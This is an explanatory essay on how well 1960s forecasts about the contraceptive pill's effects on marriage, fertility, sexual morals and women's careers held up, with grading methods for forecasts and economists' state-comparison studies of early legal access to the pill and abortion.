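# How Well Contemporaries Forecast the Social Effects of the Contraceptive Pill

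## The pill and the United States it entered

The contraceptive pill, or "the pill", is a hormonal drug that women take by mouth to prevent pregnancy. The drug company G. D. Searle made the first one, Enovid, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved as a contraceptive in 1960. Within a few years, millions of American women were taking the pill, and many people had publicly predicted its effects on the country. The journalist Steven Spencer reported in a January 1966 article, reprinted in The Saturday Evening Post's *1965*, that advocates of birth control expected more loving marriages and less strain on family budgets. Others warned of promiscuity. In April 1967, TIME's writers thought the pill might "go far toward eliminating hunger, want and ignorance" by slowing world population growth (Rothman, *50 Years Ago This Week*, 2017).

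Enough time has passed to judge these forecasts, but the pill's effects are hard to separate from those of other changes. American families got smaller, and women married later and entered the professions in large numbers. The same years also brought legal abortion, a women's movement and laws against sex discrimination, any of which might have caused changes that people credit to the pill. A forecaster could therefore be right about a trend and wrong about its cause. The forecasts have some relevance today because people are making similar ones about artificial intelligence, and with the pill we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

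### How it works and what it replaced

The pill began as a private project. According to American Heritage's *The Story Of The Pill*, the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger and the heiress Katharine McCormick met the biologist Gregory Pincus in early 1951 and asked whether a contraceptive drug was feasible. He gave a hedged yes, and McCormick eventually put nearly $2 million into the work. Pincus and his colleague Min-Chueh Chang started by repeating a 1937 experiment in which other scientists had used the hormone progesterone to stop ovulation in rabbits.

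About once a month, hormones from a woman's pituitary gland trigger ovulation, the release of a ripe egg from the ovary. During pregnancy, the body makes progesterone, which suppresses those hormones and prevents ovulation until the pregnancy is over. The pill copies this effect with a synthetic relative of progesterone combined with a second hormone, estrogen, so a woman taking it normally has no egg for sperm to fertilize. In the 1960s, women usually took one tablet a day for 20 days, beginning on the fifth day of menstruation, and could become pregnant again after they stopped using the pill.

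Before 1960 couples relied on condoms, diaphragms (rubber caps that cover the cervix), withdrawal, the calendar and, as Higgins notes in *Enovid*, homemade concoctions. The pill was far more reliable than any of these. The economists Goldin and Katz (2002) report in *The Power of the Pill* that a woman using the pill has a 0.1 percent chance of becoming pregnant within a year with perfect use, and a 3 percent chance with typical use, which allows for couples who sometimes make mistakes. The corresponding figures are 3 and 12 percent for the condom, and 6 and 20 percent for the diaphragm with spermicide.

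These yearly risks accumulate. If the typical-use risk stayed constant, about 14 percent of pill users would become pregnant within five years, compared with 47 percent of women relying on condoms and 67 percent relying on diaphragms. Real risks probably fall with time, since the most careless users tend to become pregnant first. The rates also come from a 1998 publication, so they are only a rough guide to the 1960s. Still, the difference is large enough to change what a woman could sensibly plan, especially if she wanted to spend several years in law or medical school.

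The pill also didn't have to be taken at the time of sex. A woman took it on a daily schedule, whether or not she had sex that day, and her partner had no part in it. This seems to have helped women keep using it. Richard Frank, medical director of Planned Parenthood's Chicago affiliate, told Spencer that through 1961 no more than 30 or 40 percent of its patients had kept using the methods then available, usually the diaphragm. Of those who started on the pill, 75 percent were still taking it after several years.

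But the pill required a doctor's prescription, so doctors, and the laws they worried about, helped determine who got it.

### What the law allowed

*Women's Trials* (Junod and Marks, 2002) dates the FDA's final approval of Enovid as a contraceptive to 23 June 1960; the approval on 9 May, the better-known date, was conditional. Doctors had been free to prescribe Enovid for menstrual disorders since June 1957, and the usual estimate is that more than 500,000 women were taking it for that purpose by 1959. Nobody knows how many of them wanted it as a contraceptive. FDA officials said that moral questions lay outside their jurisdiction and judged only whether the drug was safe for its intended use. As a precaution, they limited prescriptions to two years.

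State laws restricting contraception remained in force after federal approval of the pill. In 1873 Congress had passed the Comstock law, an anti-vice statute that treated contraceptives as obscene, and many states passed their own versions. Goldin and Katz count 30 states that still prohibited advertisements about birth control in 1960, and 22 with some general ban on sales. Connecticut prohibited even the use of contraceptives. Estelle Griswold, who ran the state's Planned Parenthood league, opened a clinic in New Haven in 1961 to challenge the law, and a court convicted and fined her. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the Connecticut law in *Griswold v. Connecticut* because it violated the privacy of married couples. The Court extended protection to unmarried people in March 1972, when it struck down a Massachusetts ban on selling them contraceptives in *Eisenstadt v. Baird*.

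For most young single women, neither ruling removed the main obstacle, which was their age. Doctors generally understood that they needed a parent's consent to give a minor any nonemergency treatment, and in 1969 most states counted a woman as a minor until she turned 21. That year, an unmarried woman of 18 could legally get the pill without a parent's consent in nine states. By 1971 she could do so in 30, and by 1974 in nearly all.

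The reason had little to do with contraception. The Vietnam War had made the voting age a national issue, the Twenty-sixth Amendment gave 18-year-olds the vote in July 1971, and most states lowered their age of majority around the same time. Some legislatures and courts also let "mature minors" consent to their own medical care. (Economists later used these scattered law changes to measure what the pill did.)

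In January 1973 the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade* established a constitutional right to abortion. Many young women therefore gained access to the pill and to legal abortion within a few years of each other, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

### Wives first, single women later

Married women took up the pill quickly. Goldin and Katz report that by 1965, 41 percent of married women under 30 who used any contraception were on the pill. These users made up 26 percent of all married women under 30, a group that included many who were pregnant, had just had a baby or wanted one. Spencer put the number of American users at five million at the start of 1966. Use among married women peaked around 1967.

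Single women took up the pill about five years after married women. In 1966, only 12 of the colleges that answered a survey by the American College Health Association (3.6 percent) would prescribe it to unmarried students. Yale opened a family planning clinic for all students in 1969, and other colleges soon did the same. By 1973, about 42 percent of undergraduates attended a college that provided family planning regardless of age or marital status. Some single women had got the pill earlier by telling a doctor that they were engaged or that their periods were irregular, and there is no record of a doctor being successfully prosecuted for supplying a minor. But Goldin and Katz judge that few women got around the rules in these ways.

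The change is easiest to see by birth cohort, the group of people born in the same year or span of years. Among female college graduates who had no child before 23, about 10 percent of those born in 1945 first took the pill between the ages of 18 and 20, compared with 30 percent of those born in 1950. Among all women, those born in 1948 were the most likely to have ever taken the pill, at 85 percent.

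Most evidence on single women's use of the pill comes from their later recollections. The researchers who ran the 1970 National Fertility Survey left out unmarried women because they thought it would be too awkward to ask them, so Goldin and Katz relied largely on women who recalled in 1987 when they had first taken the pill. These recollections seem accurate. Of the women born in 1952, 33 percent said they had taken the pill before they were 20, and in a 1971 survey, 34 percent of 19-year-olds said they had taken it.

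Forecasters in the 1960s had no such figures. Spencer wrote in 1966 that the pill had reached college campuses and even high schools, and repeated a story from the physician Mary Calderone about a junior-high girl who took a pill every Saturday night before her date, though a single pill does almost nothing to prevent pregnancy. Forecasters writing in 1965 could draw on five years of wide use among wives, but most students could not yet get the pill, and any effects on them could hardly show up before about 1970.

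### The safety scares

Fear of side effects held the pill back at times. The first reports linking it to thromboembolism, blood clots that can block vessels leading to the lungs, heart or brain, came from Britain in 1961. The FDA wrongly concluded in 1963 that there was no connection. According to Junod (1998), in *FDA's Approval of the First Oral Contraceptive, Enovid*, nobody had anticipated the clots when the FDA approved the pill, and researchers needed almost a decade to prove the statistical link.

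In January 1970 Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin opened hearings on whether women were hearing enough about the pill's known risks. TIME's *The Pill on Trial* reported that nine million American women were taking it by then. Feminists disrupted the hearings, angry that the senators had invited no pill users to testify, and later that year the FDA began to require a leaflet on health risks in every package.

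The hearings frightened some women into stopping the pill. *The Birth of Conspiracy*, an article in Fifth Estate, an underground newspaper of the time, cites a Gallup poll in which 87 percent of women had heard of the hearings and 18 percent said they had recently stopped taking the pill. A third of those who stopped, about 6 percent of the women polled, gave the hearings as the reason. According to Women and Social Movements' *radical women*, pill use fell for three months and then recovered.

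Both accounts are secondhand, but a short dip fits the longer record. Pill use among married women peaked about three years before Nelson's hearings, so the hearings cannot explain the peak. The pill kept spreading among young women after the hearings. Of women born in 1957, 48 percent took it before they were 20, up from 33 percent of those born in 1952.

### The country in 1960

The grade for a forecast of family size depends on the starting point, and there are two to choose from. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Total Fertility Rate by Race and Hispanic Origin* defines the total fertility rate as the average number of children women would have if they experienced a single year's birth rates at every age, and about 2.1 per woman is enough to replace the population. In 1960 the American rate was 3.65, according to FRED's *Fertility Rate, Total for the United States*, a World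 Bank series.

The other measure counts the children born to a real cohort of women. Women aged 35 to 44 in 1960 had nearly finished having children and had averaged only about 2.5, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Children Ever Born to Women 15 to 44 Years Old*. The yearly rate was a full child higher, largely because younger women were marrying and having children early. It had begun to fall before the pill arrived, after peaking at 3.77 in 1957, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Expected Number of Births over a Woman's Lifetime* (2020).

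Marriage and divorce were steady. Women's median age at first marriage was 21.5 in 1940 and stayed between 20.1 and 20.4 throughout the 1950s, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimated Median Age at First Marriage, by Sex* (2006). Divorces reached a record in 1946, just after the war. From 1955 through 1963, the annual rate stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 per 1,000 people, according to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Increases in Divorces* (1970). Loo's *Divorce* (2024) uses married women as the base, which is a better measure because only married people can divorce.

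Women's work and births outside marriage were both rising in the 1950s. The share of wives who had a job or were looking for one rose from 28.5 percent in 1955 to 31.9 percent in 1960, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Marital Status of Women in the Civilian Labor Force* (2003). The share of babies born to unmarried women rose from 4.0 percent in 1950 to 5.3 percent in 1960, according to the bureau's *Births to Teenagers and to Unmarried Women* (2003).

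| Outcome | United States, 1960 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total fertility rate | 3.65 children per woman | FRED |
| Median age at first marriage | Women 20.3, men 22.8 | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Women in the labor force | All 37.7%, married 31.9%, single 58.6% | *Marital Status of Women in the Civilian Labor Force* |
| Divorces in the year | 9.2 per 1,000 married women | Loo |
| Births to unmarried women | 5.3% of all births | *Births to Teenagers and to Unmarried Women* |

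In 1960, someone who had never heard of Enovid could have correctly predicted smaller families, more working wives and a larger share of births outside marriage just by extending the trends of the previous three years. People who forecast these changes because of the pill therefore deserve little extra credit for getting the direction right. Age at marriage and the divorce rate are harder tests, since both were roughly flat in 1960 and later rose considerably.

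## Choosing the forecasts and making them gradable

At least two writers have already graded the forecasts about the pill, and they reached opposite conclusions. The historian Elaine Tyler May published *America and the Pill* in 2010, fifty years after the FDA approved the pill. According to *Geopolitics and the Pill*, Reason's review of the book, she found that both the optimists and the pessimists of the 1960s were wrong, because the pill neither defused the "population bomb" nor made American women sexually insatiable. In her account, Margaret Sanger and Katharine McCormick made the best forecast, which was that the pill would free married women from unpredictable childbearing.

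The essayist Mary Eberstadt thinks one of the pessimists, Pope Paul VI, was right. In July 1968 he reaffirmed the Catholic ban on contraception in *Humanae Vitae*, an encyclical, or formal letter to the Church. Eberstadt argued in *The Vindication of Humanae Vitae* (First Things, 2008) that events had since confirmed his predictions, and she repeated the argument in *The Prophetic Power of Humanae Vitae* (First Things, 2018).

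### Why the two verdicts differ

May and Eberstadt agree on many of the facts, including that divorce and births outside marriage rose after 1960 and that the population planners of the time were mistaken. But they grade different forecasts. May concentrates on the promises of the pill's promoters, who, in Winner's summary in *Book Notes*, imagined that the pill would end world poverty and make marriages so happy that nobody would divorce. Eberstadt takes four predictions from one paragraph of *Humanae Vitae*: lower moral standards, more infidelity, less respect for women, and governments forcing contraception on people. Readers count the encyclical's predictions differently, and Novak (2008), in *The Shocking Turnaround on Humanae Vitae*, found three.

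They also disagree about what counts as a successful forecast. May judges the optimists wrong because they expected fewer divorces and divorce rose, but she judges the pessimists by whether the pill caused the change they predicted. According to RH Reality Check's *The Pill and the Fertility Control Revolution* (2010), she argues that the pill could have created the sexual revolution only if single women had taken it in large numbers, which they did not do in the 1960s and early 1970s. The optimists face the harsher test, because divorce might have risen even more without the pill. In that case, the pill would have reduced divorce as they expected, even though divorce rose overall.

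Eberstadt is generous to Paul VI in a different way. She cites economists who linked contraception to the decline of marriage, but her evidence for lower moral standards is mostly pornography, advertising and the complaints of feminist authors, and she gives no figures for infidelity. In her 2018 First Things essay, she adds the rise in abortion and the loneliness of old people to the evidence for Paul VI, although she writes that people in 1968 did not foresee either. Those may be real harms, but a forecaster shouldn't get credit for outcomes he didn't forecast.

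Both graders have some stake in the result. Eberstadt defends the Church's teaching. May's father did clinical research on the pill and her mother campaigned for birth control clinics, according to the Minneapolis Star-Tribune's *The birth control pill's legacy at 50*. Her father told reporters that the pill would prevent unwanted pregnancies and would not make single women promiscuous. May writes in her book that the first was perhaps the only expectation the pill fulfilled. She may well be right, but her family connection is a reason to write down the rules before grading anyone.

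*East of Eden*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, holds both that the economist Claudia Goldin is right that the pill emancipated women and that Paul VI was right about the harm. These verdicts are compatible because women's careers and sexual morals are different outcomes.

### Who made the forecasts

Most of the forecasters belonged to one of four groups: religious, medical, feminist and policy. Each group had hopes or fears about the pill, and these affected what its members predicted and how precisely.

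Religious writers mainly wanted to settle whether contraception was right. In *Humanae Vitae*, Paul VI (1968) based the ban on the doctrine that every marital act must keep its connection with procreation. He then discussed the consequences of contraception so that readers could become "more deeply convinced". Since the ban did not depend on these forecasts, he had little need to make them exact. Religious authorities were divided on the question. In church statements published alongside Christianity Today's *The Depth of the Crisis* (1960), American Lutherans saw no special moral merit or demerit in any method of birth control, while Greek Orthodox bishops warned that obstructing procreation would cost people their salvation. Paul VI's own advisory commission was also divided. Religious forecasts survive mostly in encyclicals, church statements and religious magazines.

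Doctors wanted an effective method that patients would keep using, and after 1960 they also had reason to defend the pill. When critics blamed it for immorality, its developers John Rock and Gregory Pincus replied that technology does not determine behavior, according to PBS's *The Pill and the Sexual Revolution*. Many of the doctors' forecasts come from interviews in which journalists often asked about the morals of college students, a subject on which most doctors had no special expertise.

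The feminists Sanger and McCormick wanted women to control their own childbearing. Feminists of the late 1960s also wanted single women to have the same sexual freedom as men. These feminists recorded their expectations in letters, speeches and magazine articles. The scientists who worked for Sanger and McCormick did not necessarily share those expectations. Goldberg (2010), reviewing May's book, writes that the pill's inventors neither intended nor expected its link with women's liberation.

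Officials and population campaigners wanted fewer births, above all in poor countries. Their policy forecasts are in pamphlets, speeches and official reports, and are more likely than other kinds of forecast to contain numbers and dates. Hugh Moore, who ran the company that made Dixie Cups, warned in a 1954 pamphlet that hungry people would turn to communism. He wrote that he was "not primarily interested in the sociological or humanitarian aspects of birth control". US government funding for birth control abroad rose from $2.1 million in 1965 to $131.7 million in 1969, according to Reason.

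It makes sense to group forecasts by who made them and to include the embarrassing ones, because people also made claims outside their own subjects. Rock, a gynecologist, said in 1954 that sexual energy was a greater menace to world peace than atomic energy. Sanger promoted "national security through birth control", and American Heritage reports that she thought contraceptive research might improve civilization's chances of survival. If May had graded those hopes along with Sanger's hopes for women, Sanger would look less far-sighted.

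### How selection misleads

Most people now encounter these forecasts in anniversary articles, which tend to quote the striking ones. Rothman's retrospective in Time (2017) quotes the magazine's 1967 line about eliminating hunger, want and ignorance. The cover story it came from, *Contraception*, also reported a less striking view, the consensus among physicians and sociologists that a girl who was promiscuous on the pill would have been promiscuous without it. Someone who knows only the famous line would conclude that the experts of 1967 were too optimistic.

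People also remember alarming forecasts. The novelist Pearl Buck warned in *Reader's Digest* in 1968 that the pill's effect on society might be "even more devastating than the nuclear bomb", and PBS still quotes her. Fewer people remember the feminist writer Gloria Steinem's more careful claim about cause, made in 1962, that the pill was important to the sexual revolution but was not its "opening bombshell".

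Spencer's article in The Saturday Evening Post is useful because it includes many undramatic opinions. Richard Moy, who ran the student health service at the University of Chicago, said that about 5 percent of students were sexually active and that this had always been so. Nevitt Sanford, a Stanford psychologist who had studied women at three colleges over 12 years, found that 20 to 30 percent were not virgins when they graduated. He thought the share had been about the same in the 1920s. Both men were describing the present, and anyone who took their remarks as a forecast for the 1970s might have been badly wrong. The record should still include such remarks, because expecting little change is also a forecast.

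Choosing forecasters after the outcomes are known can also make luck look like foresight. Suppose 20 people guess at random whether each of five outcomes will rise or fall. Each person has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, but the chance that at least one of the 20 will do so is 47 percent. A historian who looks back for someone who predicted the outcomes will often find one, and needs other evidence, such as good reasoning at the time, to show that the forecast was more than luck.

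The best protection is to choose forecasters without looking at how accurate they were. *The track record of futurists seems fine* tried to do this with predictions about technology by having the consultancy Arb Research grade the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were clearly not famous just for predicting correctly. For the pill, a grader can grade every forecast in a document, such as Spencer's article. This still leaves out people whom no journalist interviewed, but it stops the grader from picking only the best or worst forecasts.

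### The grading rules

The forecasts must be precise enough to check, as well as fairly chosen. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn from forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Forecasts about the pill have the same two problems he found: forecasts were often too imprecise to judge, and the data needed to judge even the precise ones could be hard to find.

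A grader therefore has to restate each forecast so that it specifies an outcome, a population, a date, a direction and a size. The restatement should be one the forecaster would probably have accepted at the time. The grader should fill in missing parts from the rest of the text, or from how other people used the same words in those years, before looking up what happened. If the forecaster gave no date, 1980 is a reasonable default for forecasts about American family life, since women who were 20 when the pill appeared were 40 by then. Forecasts about careers need a later date because those effects take longer to appear.

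The restated forecast is either a trend claim or a causal claim. A trend claim, such as "divorce will fall", is a forecast that an outcome will rise or fall, whatever the cause. A causal claim, such as "the pill will prevent some divorces", is a forecast that the pill will make an outcome higher or lower than it would otherwise have been. This causal claim can be true even if divorce rises.

Each forecast gets up to four grades:

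- Direction: whether the outcome moved the way the forecaster expected.
- Size: whether it moved by roughly the expected amount.
- Timing: whether it did so by the date.
- Mechanism: whether it happened for the reason the forecaster gave. A forecaster who gave no reason gets no grade for this.

Correct forecasts should also get more credit if they were harder to make. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020) reviews forecasts that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, collected from experts in 1964. It lists oral contraception among the predictions that came true, but the pill had already been on sale for four years by then.

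Hedged forecasts need a separate grading rule. Paul VI wrote that contraception "could" open the way to infidelity and that a man "may" lose respect for women. Read literally, these statements can't be proved wrong, because he said only that the outcomes were possible. It is fairest to grade such statements as forecasts that the outcome will become more common, while noting that the author committed himself to less.

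Some forecasts still can't be graded. Buck's comparison with the nuclear bomb, for example, has no measurable outcome. Luu, who graded well-known futurists, gave the physicist Michio Kaku a score of 3 percent but gave the trend forecaster John Naisbitt no percentage because his predictions were too vague. Ungradable forecasts should count as neither successes nor failures, but a grader should record how often each forecaster makes them, since otherwise people could protect their reputations by being vague.

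### A worked example: "sexual anarchy"

In 1966 the magazine *U.S. News and World Report* ran a feature on the pill and morality. PBS quotes one of its questions: "Can its availability to all women of childbearing age lead to sexual anarchy?" Because a question makes no prediction, we grade the forecast a worried reader would have made by answering yes. That forecast specifies a cause (the pill) and a population (women of childbearing age), but no date or size, and it is unclear what would count as sexual anarchy.

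In 1966, a reader could reasonably have taken "sexual anarchy" to mean either a large increase in premarital sex or a collapse of sexual restraint. In a 1960 article in Christianity Today, the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin used the phrase "sex anarchy" for conditions he thought already existed. His signs of looser morals included more divorce, more sex before and outside marriage, more sex crimes and a pornography trade worth $500 million a year. Some of the college women in Spencer's article saw a narrower change, in which sex between people in love had become more common but students approved of promiscuity no more than before.

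| | Mild reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Sex before marriage | Casual sex with many partners |
| Population | Single American women under 30 | Single American women under 30 |
| Date | 1980 | 1980 |
| Direction and size | Clearly more common than in 1966 | Usual for most of them |
| Claimed cause | The pill | The pill |
| Grade | Right on direction and timing, mechanism undecided | Wrong on size |

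The forecast did fairly well on the mild reading. Americans' emphasis on virginity weakened, and premarital sex became more common and more open. The exact size of the change is harder to establish because the starting point is uncertain. Time's *Morals*, a 1964 story on the "second sexual revolution", conceded that no poll could chart what people did in private. Later surveys that ask people about their youth can fill part of the gap.

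The forecast, read strictly, was wrong regardless of the pill's effect, because the predicted outcome did not happen. According to Reason, women were more likely to be "gatekeepers than maneaters" for at least a decade after the pill's release.

It is still unclear whether the pill caused the milder change. May's argument that too few single women were taking it is strong for the years before about 1968, when most colleges would not prescribe it to them. The argument is weaker for the early 1970s, when enough women were taking the pill in their teens that it could have affected how their generation behaved. A grader could reject the pill as the main cause if the grading date were 1968, but would need better evidence if it were 1980.

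### Accuracy without calibration

Even when restated well, most of the 1960s forecasts can be scored only for accuracy, meaning how often they were right, and not for calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events occur. A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 70 percent chance is well calibrated if seven of them happen. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because a 70 percent forecast is compatible with either result.

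Researchers who study expert judgment use a stricter version for quantities. In the supplement to *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each unknown number. If an expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall below the 5th percentile about 5 percent of the time, and between the 5th and the 95th about 90 percent of the time. The calibration score is a p-value that measures how plausible the actual results would be if the expert's probabilities were accurate, so a very low score is evidence that the expert is poorly calibrated.

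Forecasters' calibration can't be measured unless they gave probabilities. Suppose two people in 1965 each predicted the same ten changes, and six happened. If one was certain of all ten and the other thought each had a 60 percent chance, the first was badly overconfident and the second was well calibrated. But if neither gave a number, a grader couldn't tell their records apart. The grader could translate "could" as 30 percent and "will" as 95 percent, but then the score would depend on that translation.

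The RAND study *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) is a rare exception. Gordon and Helmer sent four rounds of questionnaires to six panels of experts and showed them summaries of the group's answers between rounds. The science panel gave probabilities that each of 49 possible breakthroughs would arrive in a given period. Gordon and Helmer used these to work out the year by which each expert thought the chance had reached 50 percent, and reported the median and spread of those years. If the panel was well calibrated, about half of the breakthroughs should arrive by their median dates.

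The experts expected cheap, effective fertility control by an oral contraceptive or other simple means to arrive earlier than almost anything else on the final list. The population panel largely agreed on when birth control would be available, but disagreed much more about how widely people would accept it. None of the six panels covered marriage, sexual morals or women's careers, so even this study gives no probabilities for most of what people expected the pill to change.

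## Separating the pill's effect from other changes

Grading a causal claim, such as "the pill will delay marriage", requires estimating what would have happened without the pill. The trend after 1960 can't show this, because so much else changed at the same time. Congress passed an equal pay law in 1963, and laws against sex discrimination followed. Wages rose, and feminists changed what many women expected from work and marriage. Abortion became legal in five states and the District of Columbia between 1969 and 1971, and nationwide in 1973. The baby boom was also ending before the pill arrived.

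The pill may even have been more a consequence of social change than a cause. The economist Gary Becker raised this possibility in 1981, as the economist Caitlin Myers (2012) notes in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*

The timing of the trends doesn't settle the matter either. Myers found that the share of women who married before 21 was 23 percentage points lower among those born in 1960 than among those born in 1940. The decline began with women who were 19 or 20 when the pill arrived. It slowed or stopped among those born in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and resumed with those born around 1955, who were 18 when abortion became legal nationwide. The first drop therefore coincides with the pill's arrival and the second with legal abortion, but most young single women in the cohorts of the first drop couldn't get the pill, and the decline paused in the cohorts in which the pill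 first spread widely among students.

### Comparing states

Economists try to separate the pill's effect from other changes by comparing states that changed their laws at different times. Their usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in outcomes where a law changed with the change where it did not.

In a made-up example, 50 percent of women in both State A and State B marry by age 23. State A then grants early legal access, the right of a young unmarried woman to get the pill without her parents' consent, and its share falls to 38 percent. State B keeps its old law, but its share also falls, to 44 percent.

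| Made-up example | Married by 23, before | Married by 23, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, which grants early legal access | 50% | 38% | −12 points |
| State B, which does not | 50% | 44% | −6 points |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | −6 points |

Whatever reduced early marriage in State B, such as higher wages or feminism, probably also reduced it in State A. An economist therefore subtracts B's change from A's to estimate the pill's effect: −12 − (−6) = −6. The two states don't need to start at the same level, because the calculation uses only changes.

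The estimate averages over all the young women in State A, including those who never took the pill. If the law led 20 in every 100 to start taking it, and only those 20 changed their plans, a 6-point drop means that 6 of them put off marriage.

The estimate is right only if early marriage in State A would also have fallen by 6 points without the new law. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can test it directly, because nobody can observe State A in the same years without the law. But researchers can, for example, compare the two states before the law changed. If early marriage was already falling faster in State A, the assumption is probably false.

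Another check is to look at ages the law should not have affected, as Martha Bailey did in *"More Power to the Pill": Erratum and Addendum* (2009). Bailey, an economist, had earlier linked early legal access to later motherhood and more paid work. She found that women with early access had slightly fewer first births by ages 18 to 21, but almost no difference by ages 15 to 17 or from 23 onward. One would expect this pattern if the laws were responsible.

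Bailey, Hershbein and Miller (2012) argue in the appendix to *The Opt-In Revolution?* that men are a poor comparison group, even though they don't take the pill. Men compete with women for jobs and marry them, so a law that changed women's plans could change men's lives as well.

A more serious problem, and the central one in the dispute about the pill, arises when a state changes two laws at once. If State A had also legalized abortion in the same year, the 6 points would be the combined effect of the pill and abortion, and we couldn't tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

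### The two natural experiments

Most studies of young single women use state differences in early legal access, an approach that began with Goldin and Katz. Pennsylvania, for example, let 18-year-olds consent to their own medical care from April 1970. Iowa lowered its age of majority from 21 to 19 in 1972, and to 18 a year later. A woman who turned 18 in the summer of 1970 could get the pill at once in Pennsylvania but had to wait about two years in Iowa. The comparison is attractive because most legislators changed these laws with the voting age in mind, and probably not because young women in their states were already marrying later.

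The drawback is that the changes came close together. *Power of the Pill?* (Deneault 2024) tallies Myers's revised dates for when 18-year-olds gained access to the pill. Of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, 25 made the change in 1971 or 1972, just as abortion was becoming legal.

The other natural experiment uses the Comstock-era bans on selling contraceptives. *Fifty Years of Family Planning* (Bailey 2013) compares states with and without these bans as the pill arrived and as the bans were repealed after *Griswold* in 1965. Before the pill arrived, the two groups of states differed only in their access to older methods. After it arrived, doctors could prescribe it freely only in some states, and this difference faded after 1965. If the pill reduced births, a gap in birth rates should have opened between the two groups and later narrowed.

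This comparison mostly concerns married women. It has a big advantage over comparisons based on early legal access, because legal abortion can't explain a gap that opened in the early 1960s, before the wave of abortion reform began in 1967.

But it is hard to say exactly where and when the bans mattered. Some states exempted doctors outright, while others exempted only the "legitimate business" of doctors and druggists, a vaguer wording that seems to have limited sales. Ohio had the vaguer exemption and dropped contraception from its obscenity law in 1965, so Bailey, Hershbein and Miller were unsure whether to date legal access there to 1960 or 1965. Many states also kept their sales bans after *Griswold* but largely stopped enforcing them, as Myers (2021) explains in *Confidential and legal access to abortion and contraception, 1960-2019*.

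### What the comparisons miss

Both comparisons measure the effect of getting the pill sooner in one state than in another, not the pill's overall effect on the country. The difference could be small, because a woman without early legal access had to wait only until she turned 21.

The subtraction also removes any effect the pill had on every state at once. In the made-up example, suppose that news of the pill lowered early marriage by 3 points in both states. Those 3 points would be part of State B's 6-point fall, so the economist would subtract them along with the effects of wages and feminism. The pill's true effect in State A would be 9 points, but the estimate would still be 6.

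The pill could have affected even women who weren't taking it. The economist George Akerlof and colleagues suggested in 1996 that the pill's existence pressured women to have sex, whether or not they took it. A girl of 15 who knew she could get the pill later might also have aimed for law school long before she needed contraception. *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*, a review by the Institute for Women's Policy Research, calls such changes "expectation effects".

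Goldin and Katz describe another indirect effect, on people who do not use the pill. If many couples put off marriage, a woman who spends her twenties in professional school will find more unmarried men when she finishes. State comparisons can capture this effect if people marry within their own states, but will miss much of it if they marry people from other states, as many college graduates do.

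### The dispute over dates

Studies of early legal access need the right date for each state's law, but Myers found that the dates used by Goldin and Katz, Bailey, Melanie Guldi and Heinrich Hock conflicted for 35 of the 51 jurisdictions. Goldin and Katz differed from Bailey on 25, by an average of 2.6 years. Errors of that size matter because most of the changes happened within a few years.

Myers then made a new list from statutes, court rulings, attorney general opinions, medical journals and newspapers.

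| Earlier list | States where Myers differs | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Goldin and Katz (2002) | 27 | 3.6 years |
| Bailey (2006) | 20 | 3.6 years |
| Guldi (2008) | 16 | 3.9 years |
| Hock (2007) | 8 | 3.3 years |
| Bailey, Guldi and co-authors, revised (2011) | 14 | 7.4 years |

Myers thought that only 5 of her 20 disagreements with Bailey's original list came from laws open to interpretation. By her dates, 15 states gave early legal access by 1969, compared with 12 by Bailey's original dates.

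Bailey and Guldi accepted that many of their dates were wrong. The appendix by Bailey, Hershbein and Miller changes the dates for 15 states, sometimes because an earlier law or ruling had been found and sometimes because Bailey had misread a statute. In Hawaii, for example, she had counted a law that let minors consent to treatment for pregnancy or venereal disease, but not to contraception.

The largest remaining disagreement concerns eight states, including Arkansas, Illinois and Utah, where women became adults at 18 and men at 21. Myers reasons that women in those states could consent to the pill at 18 as soon as it went on sale. Bailey and her co-authors reply that it is unclear whether these laws covered medical care or only matters such as marriage. Unless a statute mentioned medical consent, they use the date when the state gave both sexes the same age of majority or otherwise let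 minors consent, which for Utah is 1975.

Myers seems to have the better legal argument. Arkansas's 1873 statute made women of 18 adults "for all purposes", and courts there applied it to land sales and child support. In Illinois, women could drink at 18 and men at 21 until the legislature changed the liquor law in 1961. Legal surveys published in 1974 and 1976 also treated the lower age for women as covering medical consent. But a legal right did not guarantee a prescription. A doctor in Salt Lake City in 1961 might have turned away a single woman of 18 whatever the statute allowed. If so, Bailey's later date would be closer to actual practice.

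### The pill or abortion?

Myers used the new dates to check whether economists had credited the pill with the effects of abortion. Goldin and Katz, like Bailey, had accounted for whether abortion was legal, but not for whether a minor could get one without involving her parents. A state that lowered its age of majority to 18 gave 18-year-olds the right to consent to the pill and, once abortion was legal, to abortion. An estimate that omits the right to consent to abortion could therefore attribute the effects of that right to the pill.

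Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, concludes that access to the pill fueled the sexual revolution, but that it was access to abortion that let large numbers of women delay marriage and motherhood. In the 2012 draft, Myers used the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey, from 1979 to 1995 to study women born from 1935 to 1958 who were at least 22 when interviewed. She classified the pill in each state and year as not legally available, legal but requiring a parent's consent for minors, or legal with minors able to consent. She did the same for abortion, then calculated how much of each woman's youth, starting at age 14, fell under each condition.

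Her model has this form:

Chance of the event before age *k* = *b*₁ × (pill legal) + *b*₂ × (pill with own consent) + *b*₃ × (abortion legal) + *b*₄ × (abortion with own consent) + state, birth-year and other controls

Each term in parentheses is a share of years, from 0 to 1, and each *b* is the effect of spending all those years under that condition instead of having no legal access. The event is a first birth, a first marriage or a "shotgun marriage", which is a marriage followed by a birth in less than eight months. The controls also include a separate steady trend for each state.

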